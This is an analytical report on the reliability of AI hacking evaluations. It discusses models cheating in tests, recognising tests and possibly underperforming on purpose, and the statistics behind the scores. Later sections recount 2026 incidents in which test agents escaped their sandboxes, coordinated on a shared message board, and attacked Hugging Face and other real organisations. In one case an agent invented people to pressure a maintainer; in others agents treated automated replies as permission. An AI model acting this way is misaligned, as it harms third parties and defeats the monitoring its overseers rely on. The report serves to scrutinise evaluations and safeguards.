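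Unlike most of the disputed evaluations, this trial tested models that sometimes refused requests. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to ask at least three more times, so refusals considerably delayed about one in five AI users. These delays, as well as the models' limits, may partly explain why the benefit was small.

A few months later, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a human did little except deal with stuck processes. People with technical training had failed some of these challenges when given eight hours and a chatbot.

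This is important evidence about consumer products, because Claude Code and both models were publicly available. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from replacing a chatbot with an agent that runs its own commands. The researchers operated Claude Code themselves and did not test novices, so their conclusion that anyone able to install it could do the same is plausible but untested. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

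No comparable randomised trial of the models released in 2026 seems to exist. A 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box offers a larger but less controlled comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight completed significantly more challenges than 958 human-only teams. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. RAND's tentative result instead suggested larger gains for novices. The contest did not assign AI to teams at random, so the teams with AI may already have differed in skill or motivation.

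The two findings may also concern different parts of the work. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) studied reverse engineering, which is working out what a compiled program does. Novices with AI understood code as well as experts, but AI was a poor aid for finding flaws because it produced false positives, and judging whether a finding was real still took expertise. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on capture-the-flag tasks, but one person is too few to estimate an effect. If beginners mainly lack the ability to tell real flaws from false ones, agents that test their own exploits should help them more than chatbots do. RAND's follow-up result fits this explanation but does not prove it.

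### Too much help or too little?

People who think the tests exaggerate are right about somebody typing questions into a chat application, who has none of the support AISI provides. AISI gives the agents a harness that keeps going after wrong answers, up to 100 million tokens, and several fresh attempts at the same target. According to OpenAI, AISI also allowed internet access in its July 2026 evaluation so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker.

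This argument is much weaker for a customer with programming access. AISI's researchers deliberately used simple, general methods and regard their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per task, supplied no specialised hacking tools and used the same instructions for nearly every model. They acknowledge that more attempts or better tools could raise the scores, and that a skilled attacker could turn an agent's unfinished exploit into a working one. Lin and colleagues have published ARTEMIS for anyone to use, so an attacker doesn't need to write a good harness.

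A competent programmer can reproduce the testers' agent software and token budget for a few hundred dollars. But a customer still lacks the unfiltered model that testers often have, and a target that resets after every failure. A real company may notice the first attempt and block the second. These two differences are better reasons to discount a laboratory score than the agent software or the token budget.

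AISI recommends that testers publish scores as a curve over many computing budgets, not as a single number. For a model without its filters, the low end of the curve would show roughly what a casual user could do, and the high end what a well-funded attacker could do.

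## Errors in the scores

Each point on such a curve is a measurement that can be wrong. A model may have cheated to get the answer, remembered it from training, or deliberately underperformed because it recognised that it was being tested. The task may have had no solution. Even a flawless test leaves the result very uncertain if it consists of ten runs against one simulated network. Some of these errors overstate a model's capability and others understate it, so anyone who extrapolates from a score to a product needs to know the direction of each.

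### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that all five models it covers tried to cheat on the institute's capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate was 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that each model had 475 runs. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

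AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and if the model takes it to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. For example, a model may hack the target but not the computer that runs the test. The models often searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software to see whether it would leak the flag. Nobody had prompted them to do this, and AISI does not claim that they meant to deceive anyone.

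To find the cheating, AISI had a language model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by comparing its results with examples of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds, although any remaining false alarms would make the rates too high.

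The rates count attempts to cheat, and an attempt inflates a score only if it succeeds and goes unnoticed. AISI reviews the transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in those results. Cheating is therefore probably a small source of error in AISI's scores, but it could be a large one in a test that only counts captured flags. If every attempt the monitor detected had turned a failure into a success, GPT-5.4's score would have been 14 percentage points too high.

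Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score the run. Suppose a model captures the flag in 200 of 475 runs and cheats in 67 of those 200. Its score is 42 per cent if the cheating counts as success, 28 per cent if it counts as failure, and 33 per cent if the testers discard those runs. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the 67 honestly. Some kinds of cheating, such as breaking into the scoring system, also require hacking skill. That skill would worry a real company, even though the task was not designed to measure it.

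Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about the action in 87 per cent of its cheating cases, because it decides for itself when to write any, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything forbidden in 40 per cent of its cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

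A test can also give away answers without the model breaking any rules. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one was correct from a label in the test environment that contained "single_true".

### Remembered answers

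The flaws in an exploit benchmark are usually public, as are their fixes and sometimes working exploits. A model trained on this material may be reproducing a known exploit when it appears to be developing one. Its score would then overstate how well it could exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

OpenAI found Astra doing something similar on ExploitBench. The task gave Astra a description of a flaw catalogued in 2023 and its fix. Astra failed to build a working exploit for that flaw, but then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to take control of the program. ExploitBench gives full marks for taking control, so the attempt looked like a complete success.

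To exclude flaws that could have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built the second version of ExploitBench from 20 browser flaws that became public in the summer of 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's score fell from 100 to 39.0 per cent.

It would be easy to conclude that memory accounts for the missing 61 points, but the two figures seem to measure different things. The original score credits a flaw in full if any of five attempts succeeds. A score of that kind on 20 flaws, if it counted only full successes, would have to be a multiple of 5 per cent, so 39.0 per cent is presumably an average over single attempts. If Astra had a 39 per cent chance on every attempt at every flaw, the share it solved at least once in five attempts would be

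1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92,

or 92 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are harder than others and extra attempts help less with those. The newer flaws may also be harder on average. Memory probably inflated the 100 per cent somewhat, but the published figures do not show by how much.

Other evidence suggests that Astra's skill does not depend mainly on memory. While working on the new set, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorised. It also solved 99.2 per cent of the tasks in SRE-Bench within four attempts, and Sol solved 68.7 per cent. In these tasks, a model must work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. The benchmark's designers wrote the programs privately to keep them out of training data.

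How much memorisation matters also depends on the target. A remembered exploit for a flaw from 2024 is useless against a company that has kept its software up to date, but it may work as well as a new one against a company that has not installed updates for two years. The inflated score is therefore less misleading for the second company.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a score. A model that recognises a test may hold back to appear less capable. It may also attempt things that it would refuse to do to an actual company, because it thinks nothing is real. OpenAI similarly says that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or carelessly because it mistakenly believes the environment is a toy.

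A model in a hacking exercise will inevitably be somewhat aware that it is being tested, because an instruction to find a hidden flag makes this fairly obvious. This doesn't distort the capability score as long as the model tries its best. But the model may refuse more often when a customer asks for the same attack on a live system than it did with the testers, even with the classifiers off.

OpenAI measured awareness by searching Astra's written reasoning for signs of it. In the simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning contained such signs in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76 per cent. OpenAI also asked a model to tell the real continuation of a task from the simulated one, and it chose wrongly 42.6 per cent of the time. If the simulation were perfect, the model would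 be wrong 50 per cent of the time, so this one was fairly convincing.

The models sometimes said they suspected they were being tested, but this does not seem to explain why Astra behaved better than Sol in that simulation. Across all the tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown signs of knowing it was being tested, Astra received about 57 per cent fewer.

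Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, found much higher rates when it put a near-final version of Astra through six artificial situations. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks have a similar problem, because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake.

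All these figures depend on what a model writes down. The AI newsletter Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so the true rate may be higher than the measured one. Part of the increase from 41.1 to 50.6 per cent may come from longer reasoning, which gives a model more opportunities to mention a test.

The only evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra is a comparison. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, states that the model "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". The newsletter's author suspects that the model held back on some biology tests, because its scores there had stalled or fallen slightly while most other abilities had improved. That is possible, but one outside group found large improvements in biology, so the scores may instead reflect which tests OpenAI used.

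The evidence on whether models hold back in hacking tests is also mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra showed no sign of it on AISI's hardest network, where it succeeded in every run and was faster than its predecessor. On Irregular's tests, according to thezvi, it did no better than GPT-6 Astra. It may have underperformed deliberately, or it may not have improved at the skills Irregular measures. A success is much easier to interpret, because a model can't fake a working exploit. Evaluation awareness therefore casts more doubt on low capability scores than on high ones.

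### Tasks that nobody could solve

Broken tasks lower scores, because even a perfect model fails them. ExploitGym probably contains many. Its designers estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow the required attack, which would limit any model's score to that range. GPT-5.5 solved 13 per cent of all the tasks, which would be 19 to 22 per cent of the solvable ones. Astra scored 42.4 per cent on the updated edition. If the same estimate holds for that edition, Astra solved 61 to 71 per cent of the solvable tasks.

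Faulty marking can have the same effect. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in two browser engines, could not reliably trace an attack to the flaw behind it. OpenAI describes the result as an "error ceiling", which suggests the program rejected some correct answers. The company also retired a test of AI research skills after a review found that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

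Impossible tasks may also increase cheating. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alarm and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system. If it had, the impossible task might have been scored as a success.

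### Ten runs and one network

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April 2026. That does not mean that its true success rate was 30 per cent, because a model with a rate of 20 or 50 per cent could easily have had the same result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives the two ends of the range as

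(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the result is 11 to 60 per cent.

When a model succeeds every time, an exact calculation is simple. GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. The lower end of the interval is the success rate L at which 12 wins in a row would happen only one time in 40:

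L¹² = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.74.

The true rate on that network was therefore probably above about 74 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for some other results, including Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 hacking challenges that OpenAI built around software similar to what its internal systems use.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
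| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 27–65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1–22% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had a success rate of about 45 per cent, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. On Sandbox Bench, by contrast, the uncertainty intervals for Astra's and Sol's success rates do not overlap, so Astra is almost certainly better than Sol at these challenges.

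These intervals cover only the luck involved in repeating the same test. Somebody who wants to know how a model would do against other networks faces a second source of variation, because networks differ. If testers run a model n times on each of m networks, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(between)/m + σ²(within)/(mn).

The first term reflects how much the model's true success rate varies between networks, and the second reflects chance differences between runs on the same network. More runs shrink only the second term, so with a single network (m = 1) the first term stays at full size even after a thousand runs.

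In the extreme case, a model always defeats some networks and never defeats the others. Twelve wins on one network then count as a single observation, and the exact interval for the share of networks the model can defeat runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Wins on three different networks would raise the lower end to 29 per cent. Raising it to 74 per cent, the figure that the 12 runs on Zero Energy seem to give, would take wins on 12 different networks sampled at random from real ones. The 122 runs in AISI's July evaluation were also all attempts at one challenge.

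Even within one benchmark, results vary considerably between types of target. On Sandbox Bench, Astra broke four of the five runtimes (programs that execute other code), but only five of the 14 programs that read files and one of the three that control outgoing network traffic. The reported success rate would have been 80 per cent if only runtimes had been tested and 36 per cent if only file readers had.

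AISI's cheating rates have the same problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's suite as 95 narrow tasks, so the 475 runs were probably five attempts at each task. If every run were independent, the intervals would be 11.3 to 17.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 5.7 to 10.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, which do not overlap. If each model cheated on the same tasks every time, the effective sample would be only 95. The intervals would then widen to 8.5 to 22.5 per cent and 3.9 to 15.0 per cent, and it would be unclear which model cheats more.

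### What the corrections cost

Reading transcripts by hand is the best protection against cheating, but it is slow. AISI warns that pressure to publish quickly may leave outside testers too little time to read them, and that cheating can invalidate results entirely. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Using a model to monitor transcripts is faster, but it misses cases and may miss more as models get better at hiding what they do.

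Testers can also remove the opportunity. The updated edition of ExploitGym keeps the model offline and prevents it from installing software during a run. This makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and look things up. A score from an offline test may therefore be too low for a coding agent with internet access.

New flaws protect against memorisation for only a short time. The 20 flaws from the summer of 2026 will probably be in the training data of later models, so testers will need new ones. For each new set, experts must prepare the software and confirm that the flaws work. Keeping a set private makes it useful for longer, but then outsiders can't check the result.

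Evaluation awareness is the hardest error to correct. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic tried to measure its effect on that model in September 2025. Researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent suspicion that a scenario was fake. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good conduct. Most outside testers can't use this method because they don't have access to the model's internal activity. The experiment also tested conduct, and a similar one on hacking scores would have to make sure that suppressing the patterns did not damage the model's skill.

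Broken tasks are easier to deal with, provided experts have time to solve every task before the test. A success by any model also proves that a task is possible. The models in the original ExploitGym study together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, leaving 659 that may be very hard or impossible. Checking in advance is least practical for a network like Zero Energy, which AISI deliberately built without a known route to the goal.

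Extra runs are the cheapest correction. At the median price of $168, a hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, and a hundred successes would raise the lower end of the interval from 74 to 96 per cent. But the result would still apply to only one network. Zero Energy took five months to build, so building 12 such networks one after another would take five years. A company would learn more about its own risk from a second or third network than from the last 88 of those hundred runs.

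## Attacks that nobody asked for

A hacking score measures what a model does when it is told to attack. In the summer of 2026, models under test also attacked companies and people that no tester had chosen as targets. If a product did the same, a customer could cause a break-in unintentionally, for example by asking an agent to fill in a spreadsheet. Almost all the evidence on this comes from tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all correctly stress that such tests do not reproduce a released product. But the tests differ from products in several ways at once, and some of the conditions that led to these attacks are common in everyday work.

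### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and others on an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. The agents were supposed to be cut off from one another and from the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Some used it to exchange messages and later broke through it to reach the internet.

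The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into its systems using flaws in the company's software and login details exposed online. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process the site's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 per cent of the agents used the board and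 at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack. Many of the others presumably never found the board, so these percentages do not measure how often agents refused to join.

In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, so hundreds of them attacked a company to get around that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

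Most of the damage came from the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. Sol agents did less, but one reproduced an exploit that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and others read rows from private datasets. OpenAI had also found that its models had used login details exposed online to enter a few other accounts during unrelated evaluations.

### OpenAI's rerun

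OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, states that the models ran in settings "not reflective of OpenAI's production environments", because they lacked the cyber safeguards, system prompts and auto-review that customers' agents can have. Auto-review is a second model that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. The report offers some evidence for each of the three.

OpenAI found that its production filters would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. This is good evidence that an ordinary customer could not have repeated the incident by running the same benchmark. It is much weaker evidence that the filters would stop an attack that develops from an innocent task. The ExploitGym outputs were easy to flag because the assigned task was to write an exploit, while a request to complete a spreadsheet would contain nothing to block at the start.

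OpenAI applied auto-review to records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Some would have passed, although an agent blocked from taking most of its steps may not get far with the rest. OpenAI recommends auto-review to Codex customers, but an agent can run without it, and it examines only actions that need elevated permissions.

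After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assigned task while working on ExploitGym. The company ran the test with the light, generic prompts it uses for research models, and again with a production harness and system prompt. The production setup could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100.

A hundredfold reduction would be a very strong result, but the report is inconsistent about which product was tested. OpenAI describes the production harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as Codex's in a later one, where it gives the same reduction as a fall to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. It may have run two experiments, or described one experiment twice and named the wrong product once. The difference matters to customers because Codex gives a model a command line and lets it work for a long time, so a result for Codex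 would be more reassuring about the products most able to carry out an attack.

In the later passage, OpenAI calls the experiments "preliminary", and in both it says that the rate "can" fall this far, which could describe the best case rather than the average. OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate, the number of runs or the model's name. Without the baseline, nobody outside the company can work out how often the production version still attacked. A hundredfold cut would leave one attack in 200 attempts if the baseline were 50 per cent, but one in 10,000 if it were 1 per cent.

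Measuring such a reduction takes many runs. Suppose the baseline were 30 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the production rate was below 0.3 per cent, a tester who saw no attacks at all would need n runs such that

(1 − 0.003)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 1,000.

OpenAI can easily afford a thousand runs, but the report does not say whether it did them.

The outside investigators did not check the result either. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. They had unusual access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' private reasoning, and took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. Their work supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did in July, but OpenAI is still the only source for the claim about what the same models would have done inside a product.

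Even if the hundredfold figure is right, it applies to a particular harness and prompt. Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's API write their own system prompts, and some of these will be short and general. Agents with such prompts may behave more like OpenAI's baseline than like Codex.

### Impossible tasks and long attempts

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that depended on impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew those models away from their goal.

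The evidence for the first of these is strong. Across many attempts, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. That is 22 per cent of the benchmark, yet these tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The 700 solved tasks are 78 per cent of the benchmark, which is more than its designers' estimate of 60 to 70 per cent. Either the estimate was too low or some of the correct answers came from cheating.

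Long attempts had a similar effect. To measure maximum ability, OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its products allow. Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to end up on the message board. This makes sense because an agent tries the obvious routes first and turns to less obvious ones when those fail. A product with a lower limit would stop many sessions before that point.

Agents in a consumer product seem less likely to receive messages from other agents. The July agents shared one package service, and those that found a weakness could tell hundreds of others about it. Two customers' coding agents do not normally share such a service. However, agents on the open internet can leave messages for each other on public websites, and one agent did this in AISI's tests later that month.

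Some of the other conditions are less unusual than OpenAI's description suggests. Many everyday tasks cannot be done as requested because a link is dead, a file is missing or the user lacks a permission. Agents in a laboratory also have to break out of the test environment before they can harm anyone, while a customer's coding agent may have an internet connection and the customer's passwords from the start. The most important difference is probably that the July agents had been told to hack, while a product's agent usually has not.

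### Similar behaviour in ordinary tasks

OpenAI's own report contains the best evidence against this last argument. When the company searched its records, it found that agents had begun to do similar things in May 2026, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking.

On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, it tried and failed to get around the restriction through the package service. On 12 May, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May, an agent working on the same task did have internet access, and it searched for the file using a Hugging Face login token that the token's owner had accidentally made public.

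Another agent was told to write a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent looked around its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

The spreadsheet and protein tasks resemble requests that a customer might well give an agent, and they show that a model can start probing the systems around it without being told to hack. They also show how a model might learn to do this. Training rewarded some agents for finishing a task this way, which makes a model more likely to do it again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that cheating in general increased over the training runs behind the incident.

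None of these episodes involved a finished product, and all were far less severe than the attack on Hugging Face. The models ran without a production system prompt or auto-review. A production prompt might have prevented these episodes, since it tells Codex to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. But a habit learned in training remains in the model when it goes on sale, and the prompt and harness can only make it rarer. OpenAI says it is now changing its training to discourage unauthorised access and the exploitation of faulty tools.

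People were also slow to recognise what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board again, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

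### Tests on the live internet

In AISI's incident in late July, the institute had given the agents internet access, so they did not need to escape. The 122 runs compared two simulated networks. Of these runs, 43 used Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, 35 used Sol, and 44 used five other models.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, across nine runs (21 per cent of its runs). Sol took the other two, both in one run (about 3 per cent of its runs). AISI counted none by the other five models. Saying that "AI agents" attacked outsiders in 8 per cent of runs would therefore describe none of the models well.

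The runs were not independent either, and one agent's bad run may have made the next agent's more likely. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people who pressed the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that Sol's two actions included reusing a login token that another lab's agent had left in public.

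AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour, including mistakes in the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without leaving the assigned network. AISI also had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. But the faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is also not certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

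Misunderstanding played a larger role in tests run by Irregular. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one exercise the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and a model attacked the real company's website. OpenAI stresses that its model exploited only a basic weakness and appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise.

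After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and took credentials and several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

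The classifiers and monitoring were off in these runs, but the models still had their ordinary safety training. This makes the cases more relevant to products than tests on a "helpful-only" model. The refusals and good habits that Anthropic trained into its models did not prevent the attacks.

### Anthropic's second look

In July, Anthropic judged that the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which the company published on 9 September, withdrew much of that judgment. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company had found a fourth incident, from January, that its July search had missed. This one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company now believed that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet,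 and too willing to risk harm to finish a task. It was most worried about Mythos 5.

Researchers studied this by replaying parts of the original sessions with altered evidence. At the point where Opus 4.7 was attacking the real company, it continued to act against the target in about 69 per cent of replays. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the rate was 67 per cent. When they added a notice from the company's system that outsiders had no permission to enter, the rate fell to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions were reading. When the user firmly said that access was prohibited, the rate fell to zero.

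This experiment partly supports OpenAI's hundredfold figure, because it shows that a sentence about authorisation can completely change a model's behaviour. Production system prompts contain such sentences. But Mythos 5's behaviour was harder to change. Signs that its environment was real made no meaningful difference, even when it acknowledged that real people might be harmed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The two tests are not quite comparable, because the researchers varied the signs of realism for Mythos 5, not its permissions.

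The early version of Opus 4.6 shows how much a model's behavior can depend on the harness. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, the model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine. In a chat application or coding agent, a model that tries to give up can normally tell the user.

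In July, Anthropic claimed that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the incidents. In September, it tested this claim on the three main incidents. The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking the user each time, would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic also tests monitoring that runs closer to real time, and reports that its newest blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

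These are better grounds for confidence than OpenAI's rerun, because Anthropic reports which safeguard would have worked in which case. But there were only three incidents, and the company chose the safeguards after it knew what they had to catch. As with OpenAI, the cyber classifiers were applied to sessions that began with an instruction to hack.

Anthropic considers the behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", when nobody has told the model to attack anything. Its search partly supports this. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many tests and training sessions unrelated to hacking, and had a model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no further case as serious as the four it already knew about.

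The rate of these attacks depends on the denominator. The six runs in the July review are one in 23,500. The fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, which is one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that a model reviewed and one in 69 million of all those scanned. Most of the 481 million sessions scanned probably gave the model no real system to attack, so the lowest rate mainly reflects a lack of opportunity.

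To test for this behaviour, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of them, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating that they thought the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would treat a real company. However, Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation when it attacked real systems.

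### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI ran a similar test on GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time on a simulated internet that included open-source projects and their maintainers. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*.

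The two non-zero rates are consistent with 14 successes in 48 runs for Astra and three in 48 for Sol. If those are the counts, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The result seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Skill may explain part of the difference. To complete an attack, a model must invent a believable identity, write the code and get past a reviewer, so a weaker model that tried just as often would succeed less. But AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to explain everything. The two tests also covered different work. OpenAI's consisted of coding tasks, and a model that is more careful in those can still be more ruthless in a hacking exercise.

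AISI's set-up made an attack more likely in several ways. The cyber classifiers were off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra also received a summary of earlier failed attempts. This summary may have pushed it towards unusual methods. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still carried out complete attacks, but only occasionally.

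Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a person. A user at the keyboard would presumably refuse, but a user who leaves an agent running overnight and tells it to decide for itself has created conditions much like those in AISI's test.

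AISI regards the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation, since Astra may have behaved worse because it thought nobody could be hurt. AISI still thought the model might attempt such things outside a simulation. It noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them, but did not measure how often they succeed. The most useful missing experiment would be to run the same simulation with those safeguards on, which would measure how well they work without relying on OpenAI.

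### Has it happened in ordinary use?

When AISI published its incident report in August, it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files.

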